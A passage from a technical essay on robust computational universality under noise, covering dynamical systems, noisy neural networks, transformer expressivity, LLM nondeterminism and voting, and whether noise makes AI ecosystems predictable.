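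The regions can differ in size and have no minimum size, so infinitely many can fit in a bounded space. This makes the requirement much weaker than tolerating a fixed noise level, which allows only finitely many reliable configurations in such a space.

Cotler and Rezchikov proved that a smooth map of a disc can be robustly universal. They write each half of the tape in base 3 with the digits 0 and 2, and give each string an interval instead of a point. The string 1 gets the interval from 0.556 to 0.667, and the string 11 gets the one from 0.852 to 0.889. A string whose last 1 is in the twentieth place gets an interval about 10⁻¹⁰ wide. The intervals for the two halves of the tape form the sides of a rectangle.

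The map moves, stretches and squeezes these rectangles much as Moore's map does, and the gaps between them leave room to join the map's pieces smoothly. When the machine writes on a blank cell, the tape gets longer and the map squeezes the rectangle into a smaller one. If the machine is reversible, the map can be invertible.

The map carries each rectangle exactly onto the next, so a state near an edge has no margin for error. The theorem therefore allows for an error in the starting point, but not for new errors at every step.

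### Why a finite volume is not enough

A robustly universal system in a bounded space must shrink the volume of some regions. Suppose instead that a system with finite total volume preserves volume and simulates a machine that adds a 1 to its tape at every step, forever. The region for the machine's first configuration has positive volume. The images of this region after each step all have the same volume, and they don't overlap because they lie in the regions for different configurations. If the first region takes up a thousandth of the space, at most a thousand images fit, but running the machine forever would produce infinitely many.

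Every universal machine can simulate this adding machine, so no such system is robustly universal, whatever the encoder and decoder. This rules out both the area-preserving map behind the ideal fluid flow on a sphere and frictionless mechanical systems whose positions and velocities stay bounded. Noisy reversible circuits have a similar limitation.

### Why Axiom A systems run out of memory

Many strongly chaotic systems fail for a different reason. A state is non-wandering if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has orbits that start there and later return. In an Axiom A system, the non-wandering states form a closed, bounded and uniformly hyperbolic set, with periodic points arbitrarily close to every state in it. Stephen Smale showed in 1967 that this set splits into finitely many pieces, called basic sets, and in a bounded space every orbit approaches one of them. In the double well,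 the basic sets are the two valley floors and the hilltop.

A universal machine can simulate a memory with any number of settings that never change. In a robust simulation, each setting has a closed region that the system eventually maps back into itself. An orbit that starts in the region approaches a basic set, so the region contains part of that set. Cotler and Rezchikov showed that slightly changing the starting point gives an orbit that comes close to every point of the basic set, so the region contains all of it. The regions do not overlap, so there cannot be more settings than basic sets. If the system visits several parts of a basic set in turn, each part counts separately. The double well can store one bit, with one region around each valley floor. The hilltop cannot have its own region because states near it roll into the valleys.

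Axiom A systems include all structurally stable ones, whose dynamics stay the same, up to a continuous change of coordinates, under any sufficiently small change to the rule. The shadowing lemma and the results on zero-noise limits also work best for Axiom A systems. The chaotic systems whose simulations are best justified therefore cannot compute robustly in this sense.

Cotler and Rezchikov also proved a bound on halting time for structurally stable maps of an interval. Suppose the decoder takes time proportional to the length of its output, and every machine step takes the same number of map steps. If the machine halts from a configuration of length n, it does so within C·D^(2ⁿ) steps, where C and D are constants. Halting is then decidable, because an algorithm can run the machine for that many steps and check whether it has halted. With D = 2, D^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 10³⁰⁸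 for n = 10, so the bound is too large for this to work in practice except for very short configurations.

The proof relies on these maps having finitely many attracting cycles. A simple decoder can't assign an extremely small region to a short configuration, so every region contains a point that gets close to an attracting cycle within a known time. Once the whole region is near the cycle, following it for a limited further time shows whether the machine will halt.

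Maps that thoroughly mix the whole space, such as (x, y) → (2x + y, x + y) mod 1, are even more limited and can robustly simulate only machines that always halt. Mixing eventually carries part of every region into the halting region. A robust simulation never splits a region between two configurations, so once part of a region gets there, the machine has halted.

### A conjecture about generic maps

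Many smooth systems are neither volume-preserving nor Axiom A. Cotler and Rezchikov conjecture that a generic smooth, invertible map of a bounded space is not robustly universal. A property is generic if it holds for every map in some intersection of countably many open, dense sets of maps. An arbitrarily small change can then give any map the property.

They proved the conjecture for simulations where every machine step takes the same number of map steps and the regions shrink and nest inside one another as the tape gets longer. A universal machine can run in a loop that never reads the distant part of its tape. Each infinite string of symbols on that part then gives the map a different periodic point of bounded period. There are uncountably many such strings, but a generic map has only countably many periodic points.

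The disc map meets both conditions, so it is not generic. The proof does not work if the number of map steps can vary, because the periods may then grow without limit.

### Storing the tape as whole numbers

In an unbounded space, infinitely many regions can have the same size. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu used this fact in the 2000s to build smooth universal systems that tolerate a fixed error at every step.

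Storing the tape as whole numbers instead of fractions keeps any two different configurations at least 1 apart, however long the tape is, so a smooth function can correct errors by approximate rounding. For example, x − sin(2πx)/2π leaves whole numbers unchanged and reduces an error of 0.2 to about 0.05. Applying it again reduces the error to less than 0.001. If the tape is written in base 4, adding a symbol next to the head multiplies the number by 4, which raises the remaining error to about 0.003. The total error therefore always stays below 0.2, even if every step adds a new error of up to 0.19.

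The drawback is the system's size, because a tape of 100 symbols in base 4 needs numbers up to about 10⁶⁰. If neighbouring whole numbers were an atom's width apart, the system would need to be about 10⁵⁰ metres across, while the observable universe is about 10²⁷.

In *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) mention a later proof by Graça and Ning Zhong that an analytic map of one variable is enough for robust simulation on an unbounded domain. Rojas and Yampolsky return to a bounded system and ask how common computing power is within a family of maps.

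### Reading answers from the logistic map

Rojas and Yampolsky treat the logistic map x → ax(1 − x) as a device whose only setting is a. Its output is the *kneading sequence*, which records the orbit that starts at the map's peak, x = 1/2. Each state after the starting point is recorded as 1 if it is at least 1/2 and as 0 if it is below. For a = 3.8, these states are 0.95, 0.18, 0.56, 0.94, 0.23, 0.67 and so on, so the sequence begins 101101.

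An *observer* is a fixed rule that quickly turns each whole number n into a word of 0s and 1s. The device outputs "yes" for question n if this word appears anywhere in the kneading sequence. The same observer applies to every value of a, so it cannot do the computing for the map.

An algorithm that predicts the answers is allowed to read as many digits of a as it needs. Otherwise, an uncomputable a could make the questions undecidable simply because the algorithm had no access to its digits.

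Rojas and Yampolsky proved that for almost every a between 0 and 4 (all values except a set of total length zero), an algorithm can answer these questions in polynomial time. The algorithm and its running time may depend on a. For some of these values, the orbit approaches an attracting cycle, so the kneading sequence eventually repeats and the answers are easy to find.

For almost all the others, the map is chaotic, but two facts make prediction possible. The orbit stays at least a constant divided by N² away from 1/2 during the first N steps, and errors grow at most fourfold per step. About 2,020 bits of precision, plus a number of bits that depends on a, are therefore enough to find the first 1,000 symbols.

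Second, the orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of an interval around 1/2, or of several intervals that it visits in turn. A word therefore appears in the sequence if some small range of starting points in the interval produces it. An algorithm can check this by comparing the word and its endings with the beginning of the kneading sequence. With a single interval, the first 101 symbols are enough to decide whether a given 100-symbol word will ever appear, so the algorithm needs no endless simulation even though the map is chaotic.

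### Exceptional settings

There are also computable values of a for which the questions are undecidable. Near a certain value of a between 3.85 and 4, Rojas and Yampolsky can make the kneading sequence encode any binary message after a fixed opening, with each 0 written as 010 and each 1 as 110.

Their message is a record of a computation that runs all programs for longer and longer. Whenever program n halts, they add a codeword for n. Markers prevent one codeword from appearing inside another or across the boundary between two, so the observer's word for n appears in the kneading sequence if and only if program n halts. Each additional symbol confines the parameter a to a smaller interval, and the intervals shrink to a single value. An algorithm can compute this value to any number of digits, so reading the digits does not make the halting problem decidable.

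This seems a weaker kind of universality than Moore's. His map has a fixed rule with finitely many pieces, and only the starting point depends on the program. Here the digits of *a* already contain the results of running every program, so the map mostly reads out stored results instead of computing them.

Because the exceptional values have total length zero, adding a random error to one of them, spread evenly over a range around zero, gives with probability one a value for which the questions are decidable, however small the range.

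### Hardness and entropy

Topological entropy measures how quickly the number of distinguishable orbits grows with their length, and it is positive if this growth is exponential. Rojas and Yampolsky proved that every logistic map that is universal in their sense has positive entropy.

They did this by checking the maps with zero entropy. In all but one of them, the peak's orbit approaches an attracting cycle, so the questions are decidable. The exception is the map at the Feigenbaum parameter, about 3.57, where the cycle has doubled in length infinitely often. Its kneading sequence is built by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing 1 with 10 and 0 with 11, which gives 1, 10, 1011, 10111010 and so on. Any word of up to eight symbols in the sequence also appears in one of three 16-symbol blocks, and similar blocks exist for longer words.

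Positive entropy alone does not make prediction hard, since typical chaotic logistic maps also have it. Universality does not always require positive entropy either. Cotler and Rezchikov mention a zero-entropy flow on a sphere that is universal, although under a less robust definition of computation than theirs.

Everett (2026), in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*, claims a more general link between hardness and entropy. The the problems involve deciding whether any of up to about 2ⁿ ordered starting points reaches a target after n steps. Everett's theorem states that if every algorithm for such a problem needs exponential time in n, the system has positive entropy.

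The proof does not seem to establish this. It estimates entropy from the number of orbits that can be told apart after k steps at a resolution of 2⁻ᵏ. For the rule x → x on an interval, this number is about 2ᵏ only because the resolution gets finer as k grows. The same reasoning would give this rule positive entropy, but its entropy is zero because no point moves. The theorem may still be true, but it would need a different proof.

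Nobody has proved that any of Everett's problems lacks a polynomial-time algorithm, either. The problems are in NP, because a computer can quickly check whether a single starting point reaches the target. Such a proof would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture.

### What "almost every" means for a designed system

The result about almost every a applies to a setting chosen at random from a continuous range. Engineers do not choose designs this way. Nearly all random arrangements of electronic parts would fail to compute anything useful, but that is no evidence that a particular machine cannot compute.

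However, a designer also needs some tolerance for error, and the exceptional logistic maps have none over an unlimited run. Different messages of m symbols need separate intervals of a, so on average a designer must set at least m binary digits of a correctly to produce m symbols. In the shortest version of the code, the codeword for program 5 and the spacer after it take up 17 symbols, so fifty binary digits could record at most about three programs with codewords that long.

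The rule in the previous section that rounds every variable to 0 or 1 avoids this problem, because every sufficiently similar rule performs the same computation. Such rules may be rare, but they have positive probability, so a designer can build one with imperfect parts. A process that tests many candidates and keeps the best could also find one. The theorem about typical logistic maps does not make the PSPACE-hard questions about such computers any easier.

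## From the 1990s to 2026: neural networks and language models under noise

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. In a recurrent network, the units feed back into one another, so the network is a dynamical system whose state is the list of its units' values. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and this is one way a rare system that computes reliably can be found.

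### Exact networks can run any program

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. At every step, each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of the other units' values, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

The network stores each half of the tape as a number in base 4 and shifts its digits, much as Moore's maps do. The digit 1 represents the symbol 0, and the digit 3 represents the symbol 1. To read the symbol nearest the head, a unit computes 4q − 2, where q is the stored number. The result is at least 1 if the symbol is 1 and negative if it is 0, so the cut-off makes it exactly 1 or 0.

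The simulation takes about four network steps for each step of the machine. The universal network in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) had just under 100,000 units, and the 1992 version had 1,058. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) reports that three units with fractional values are enough if all the others take only the values 0 and 1.

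It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given unit ever reaches 0 or the network ever settles down. But like Moore's maps, these networks need exact numbers, and the number of digits can grow in proportion to the running time. Šíma notes that any fixed limit on precision reduces the network to a finite automaton.

### With noise, only finite automata remain

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. Strings with an even number of a's form a regular language, because two states are enough to track whether the count so far is even or odd. Strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s do not, because the machine would have to remember the number of 0s, which has no upper limit.

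In 1996 Michael Casey claimed that a recurrent network with noisy units can recognise only regular languages if its answers must always be correct. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in his proof. Casey had assumed that a bounded region can contain only finitely many separate pieces of positive size, but the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. He repaired the proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

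Maass and Orponen proved the result for a much wider range of noise, including Gaussian noise, and for networks that are correct only with some fixed probability above 1/2. Noise gives the network's state a smooth probability distribution over a bounded region, and only finitely many such distributions can differ from one another by more than a given amount. Later processing can't separate two strings that lead to almost the same distribution, so the network effectively has only finitely many states.

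They also showed that this limit is exact when the noise is bounded and small enough. For every regular language, some network recognises it without mistakes as long as the noise never exceeds some positive bound.

### Remembering one early bit

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and it limits neural networks much more than bounded noise does. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that networks with Gaussian noise can recognise only *definite* languages. A language is definite if there is a number r such that the last r symbols of any string longer than r determine whether the string belongs to the language. No such network can reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string begins with 0, although this requires remembering only one bit.

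For example, suppose a network stores one bit in a single unit, which the first symbol sets to −1 or 1. At each later step, the network moves the unit to the nearer of −1 and 1, and noise then displaces it. If the noise never exceeds 0.5, the unit never crosses 0 and the bit lasts forever. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, the unit crosses 0 with a probability of about 0.00003 per step. The chance that the bit is correct falls to 90% after about 3,500 steps and continues to fall towards 50%.

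The general proof works in the same way. One noisy step from any two states leads to distributions that overlap by at least some amount c. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction c of the difference between the distributions, and after t steps at most a fraction (1 − c)^t of the original difference is left. More units or a better design can make c smaller but can't make it zero. *Noisy Neural Networks and Generalizations* (Siegelmann, Roitershtein and Ben-Hur) extended the argument to many other noisy systems, with discrete or continuous states, whose starting state loses its influence in this way. It also proved that these systems tolerate small errors in their design. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) later proved the weaker limit, to regular languages, under very mild conditions.

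However, the theorem is about strings of unlimited length. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.25, the bit is another example of a metastable state, and it stays at least 90% reliable for about 10²² steps, which would take more than 400,000 years at a billion steps a second.

Training alone can produce such protection. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks of 20 units with strong noise in the active units. A unit in the middle of its range passes the noise on, while one near −1 or 1 mostly absorbs it, so training pushed the active units to those two values. On a task that required remembering the first symbol of a string, the networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but made no mistakes on strings of a million. Standard LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design,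 began to fail well before the end of the long strings. When the researchers displaced the state of a noise-trained network, it returned to its usual values within a few steps.

### What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The model then scores every possible next token.

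A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token. What it can compute in those steps depends on its numerical precision. To average n positions evenly, attention has to give each one a weight of 1/n, which a fixed number of bits can't represent once n is large enough. Theorists therefore often allow a number of bits proportional to log n. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.

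*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can compute only functions in AC⁰. These are the functions computed by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot compute parity, for example. The limit remains even if the model first writes a number of tokens proportional to log n, where n is the input length.

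With logarithmic precision, transformers can also compute some functions that need majority gates. The class of circuits with these extra gates is called TC⁰. According to *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), these transformers can compute exactly the functions in TC⁰ if they also have blank tokens as working space.

### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate steps can read them back, so it is no longer limited by its number of layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with logarithmic precision and a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.

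These results often assume an idealised form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers. Its transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved, so the earlier tokens contain enough information to reconstruct the tape.

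Each transformer in this construction works only up to a chosen number of steps t. The number of layers and the number of units per layer grow in proportion to log t, but the required precision hardly grows. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is enough for about 10³⁸ tokens. In some earlier constructions, the same kind of rounding can cause errors in short texts even with 32 bits.

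The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether it does by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. When the models wrote out the whole search, they failed once the text became long enough. Larger models could handle longer texts, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference. Models of the same size reliably solved very hard Sudokus when they regularly replaced what they had written with a short summary.

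### Adding an external memory

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, it has about 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. If a fixed rule determines each next token, the model is a finite deterministic system, so whether it ever stops is decidable in principle.

A simple program can connect the model to an unlimited memory. At each step, the program gives the model the current state and one symbol from memory. The model outputs a new symbol, a new state and a direction to move, and the program carries out the instruction. The model then acts as the control unit of a Turing machine. To simulate the universal machine with 17 states and five symbols mentioned earlier, the model only has to choose correctly from 85 instructions.

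This universality depends on the unlimited store and reveals little about the model itself, because a printed table of 85 instructions would work just as well. *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020) makes a similar point about recurrent networks. It describes them as technically universal but most like finite automata, and gives them a separate tape.

Real storage is finite. A one-terabyte disk has eight trillion bits, so the model and disk together still have finitely many configurations, and a larger disk only raises the number. A model that writes summaries also has limited memory. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, such a model can run for any length of time, but each summary has to fit in the context window. As with other finite computers, the undecidability disappears, but general prediction can still be PSPACE-hard as the memory grows.

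### Rounding, sampling and mistakes

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. Rounding can cause this because the order of additions can affect a rounded sum, just as the order of multiplications can affect the computed values of the logistic map. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The model's scores for a user's next token can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

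Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

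The variation therefore came from deterministic rounding and an input the user could not see, not from random hardware faults. It changes the text only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but one changed token can lead to a completely different continuation.

Most services also deliberately choose tokens at random. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores 2 apart, the lower-scoring one has a 12% chance at T = 1 but only about two chances in a billion at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring token. A program that records its random numbers can repeat its choices if the scores are also identical.

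Answers can vary in either way without being wrong. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace were correct. Fixing the order of additions and setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answer repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Tokens as exact storage

Once the model has chosen a token, the computer stores the token's position in the vocabulary as a whole number. The next step reads this number exactly, however close the scores were. A small error in the scores therefore either changes the token or leaves the text unchanged. In the networks of Maass and Sontag, by contrast, noise displaces the whole state at every step.

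The random choice of tokens is more like the faults in the Turing machine of Çapuni and Gács, which affect only the head's current operation and not the rest of the tape. It leaves earlier tokens unchanged, so a language model can usually determine from the first token whether a text began with 0.

This works only as long as the token stays in the context window. To keep the bit for longer, the model has to copy it into a summary or a file. If the model copies the bit from one summary to the next and gets it wrong with probability 0.001 each time, the bit has only about a 57% chance of being correct after 1,000 summaries. A file that the model never rewrites avoids these copying errors, although the model can still misread it.

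### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested whether repeated voting can make a language model's long computation reliable. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

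Each move came from a separate call to the model GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new positions. For typical replies, the error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. If it were exactly 0.1%, the chance of making every move correctly without error correction would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

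For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a reply is correct with probability p and that there is only one possible wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that the correct answer wins, swapping the two answers gives a sequence that the wrong one wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

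1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors if 0.1% of replies are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | almost 0 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% | almost 0 |
| 8 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97.6% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, like the width of von Neumann's bundles of wires. Voting can work for any error rate below 50% in this model because ordinary software counts the votes and passes the winning answer to the next call, whereas von Neumann's voting gates could themselves fail.

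Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3 and completed the puzzle without error, using more than three million calls. They took the first vote for each move at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, although one move needed 18 rounds.

### When voting fails

The formula assumes that replies to the same question are wrong independently of one another. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This rules out a strong tendency to repeat mistakes, but a test of this size would probably miss a problem that affects only one move in 100,000, or about ten moves in the full puzzle.

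The full run did show shared errors. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model had got stuck going over the same problem. The system therefore discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This reduced the number of shared errors, but a few moves still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason.

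Voting lowers accuracy if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. If a reply is correct with probability 0.4 and there is one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. A single move of this kind could spoil the whole solution. Asking again at temperature 0 does not help either, because the reply is the same apart from rounding effects. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes, so that the replies do not all depend on one unlucky prompt. Using different models could also help, if they do not share the same mistakes.

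The task also has to divide into small steps whose answers software can compare. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves with an error rate of 0.1% per move, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would typically need tens of thousands of replies to get two correct ones that matched. In the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. They report promising early results with a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself. However, planning and open-ended work often have no single correct next step to vote on.

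When voting works, the instructions determine the system's output, and the model's randomness makes that output no easier or harder to predict. The Towers of Hanoi is easy to predict because a short formula gives every disk's position after any number of moves. If the 85 instructions of a universal machine replaced the puzzle's strategy, the same voting method could run any program that fits in the store, including programs with no known shortcut for predicting their output.

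## 2023 to 2026: whether noise in AI ecosystems erases information

An AI ecosystem is a collection of AI models and agents that affect one another through messages, files, markets and code. An agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a model, such as sending an email or editing a file. One agent may write a program, a second may run it, and a third may trade on the result.

Several writers argue that the only way to predict an AI ecosystem is to run it. One possible objection is that noise makes many other systems easier to predict in the long run.

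### The argument from universality

Wolfram expects AIs to use the full power of computation. By his Principle of Computational Equivalence, their behaviour will then be irreducible. He argues that rules will not make it predictable, because working out all the consequences of the rules is irreducible too. He imagines an "AI constitution", written in precise computer language, that governs a huge network of automatic contracts. However well people drafted it, some of its consequences would surprise them, and if the system ran entirely by itself, it would lack the ways human law has to correct them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI cannot predict an irreducible process by jumping ahead of it either.

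Wolfram concedes that present models may not be irreducible. Data passes through a neural network once per token, and he considers a single pass too shallow for irreducible computation. He suspects that a model like ChatGPT could in principle carry out any computation by rereading its own text, but that it hardly ever does so in practice. Agents that write and run code avoid this limit, because the code can be any program. Their universality comes from ordinary software, and the argument applied to computer networks long before they contained AI.

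Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give a more formal argument. They imagine an agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose answers settle if the machine halts but keep changing if it never does. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent's answers will settle would therefore solve the halting problem.

They conclude that the question is undecidable for any agent based on a language model. This does not follow, because undecidability applies to a whole family of cases, not to each case in it. For example, an agent that always answers "yes" has obviously settled. They also claim that the same proof shows it is impossible to steer an AI, but their own proposal relies on people and AIs steering other AIs.

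Other versions of the argument are more modest. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) treats an agent and its environment as complex dynamical systems and argues that nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that a general procedure for certifying AI systems is unlikely because of computational limits, but that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

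### A reply from noise and finite size

Nobody appears to have published a full reply based on noise, but the theorems in earlier sections suggest one. A reconstruction might go as follows:

1. Every real ecosystem has finite storage, so its long-run behaviour is decidable in principle.
2. Models choose words at random, and hardware sometimes fails. If these errors can eventually carry the system from any state to any other, it has a single long-run distribution, which an algorithm can compute.
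3. If noise also erases most information about the past at every step, the system has little memory. A computer then needs little memory to predict its statistics, and may be able to do so faster than the system runs.

The nearest published argument, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommends building AI systems that always halt, so that their properties become decidable. This works for a question about one input, because anyone can run the system and look at the result, but it is not enough for questions about all inputs. For example, a program can take a number n, run another program for n steps, and output 1 if that program has halted. It always halts, but an algorithm that could decide whether programs of this kind ever output 1 would solve the halting problem. Limiting the length of inputs removes the undecidability, although checking every input may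 take far too long.

A system can therefore be finite and still be impractical to predict. As explained earlier, predicting finite computers can be PSPACE-hard as their memory grows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Knowing that a system has a single long-run distribution also helps little if the system would take millions of years to approach it.

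The reply therefore depends mainly on whether noise erases most information about the past. That depends on whether noise changes stored data or only new choices, whether anything repairs the damage, whether errors are independent, and how much of the stored information affects later behaviour.

### Random choices and exact records

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a word for something. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran one with up to 150 agents. At each step, one agent proposes a word from its list. A language model playing the other agent sees the word and its own list and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, both agents delete all their other words. If it answers no, it adds the word to its list unless the word is already there.

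The researchers varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, from 0.05 to 2. At the highest setting, agents using Llama 3.1 8B eventually rejected words already on their lists about 45% of the time, but the population still agreed on one word. The noise affects the agents' choices, but software stores their lists exactly. Because agents invent words only when their lists are empty, once only one word is left, the agreement lasts forever, however random the answers are.

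More randomness even helped agents running one model, Phi-3 14B, to agree. At a temperature of 0.05, they had not agreed after 175,000 exchanges, and each still had about 30 words on its list. At a temperature of 2, the average list shrank to about one word within roughly 10,000 exchanges. The paper's abstract says that populations always reached consensus, but its results section reports the exception at 0.05.

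Random choices can also create information that lasts. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) models agents that each hold a probability for every possible label. A speaker draws one label at random from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. Suppose that every agent starts with "dog" and "cat" at 50%, and α is 0.2. A listener that hears "dog" raises its probability to 60%, so it is more likely to say "dog" to the next agent. Other agents learn from these chance choices, and the population tends towards agreement on a label that no agent preferred at the start. If the agents shared their full probabilities instead of single labels, both labels would stay at 50%.

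Noise erases much more when agents have to rewrite the stored information. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each model received a text, produced a new version and passed it to the next model. Properties such as the text's length, toxicity and positivity drifted towards particular values, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Where the pull is strong, the final text reveals little about that property of the original.

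How much of a message survives also depends on the instructions agents receive. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that experiments may exaggerate the persistence of messages if they tell agents to pass them on "as accurately as possible". It tested this by comparing that instruction with a neutral one and with an instruction to be inaccurate, using 100 chains of 15 agents for each. A file that no model rewrites avoids this dependence on instructions.

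### Repair and the lifetime of one bit

Hardware faults also corrupt stored data, but repair can make the data last far longer than the equipment. If a bit flips with probability 10⁻⁶ an hour, a single copy lasts 10⁶ hours on average, or about 114 years. A system that keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value every hour loses the bit only if at least two copies flip in the same hour. If faults are independent, the probability of this in any given hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², so the bit lasts about 3 × 10¹¹ hours on average, or 38 million years.

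Extra copies help little without repair. If the system never reset the three copies, their majority would first be wrong after about 10⁶ hours on average, no better than a single copy. With monthly repairs, the bit would last about 53,000 years.

Larger records need more protection. A system storing a billion bits would lose about one bit every two weeks if it kept three copies of each, and about one every 11,000 years if it kept five.

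Real storage systems use codes that take up less space, but they also combine redundancy with repair. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents. If the contents change by accident, the checksum almost always stops matching, and the system can replace the damaged copy with a good one. Version-control software such as Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, also keeps earlier versions. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, the deletion may spread to every live copy, but a programmer can still recover the file from its history.

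These methods preserve false information as reliably as true information. If an agent writes a wrong figure in a report, the checksum protects the wrong figure. This harms accuracy, but it does not support the reply from noise, because the figure can still influence other agents.

Populations can also repair their shared conventions without being designed to. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies populations of language models in which a committed group always promotes a new convention. The group can displace the established convention only if it reaches a critical mass. If it is smaller, the other agents maintain the old convention, somewhat as correct cells restore faulty ones in Toom's rule. The critical mass depends on the model, the population size and which of the two conventions is established. In some cases, a group can change the convention more efficiently by going through intermediate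 ones.

### Errors that copies and models share

The 38-million-year estimate assumes that each copy fails independently. A software bug, a mistaken command or an attacker could change all the copies at once, and a majority vote cannot correct this. The table shows how long the bit lasts if a given share of the faults affects every copy. The shares are illustrative assumptions, and each copy still has a total fault probability of 10⁻⁶ an hour.

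| Share of faults that affect all copies | Lifetime with three copies | Lifetime with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 million years | 11 trillion years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 million years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 in 100 | 11,000 years | 11,000 years |
| All | 114 years | 114 years |

Even if only one fault in 10,000 is shared, a fourth or fifth copy barely extends the bit's lifetime, which is still far longer than any computer's.

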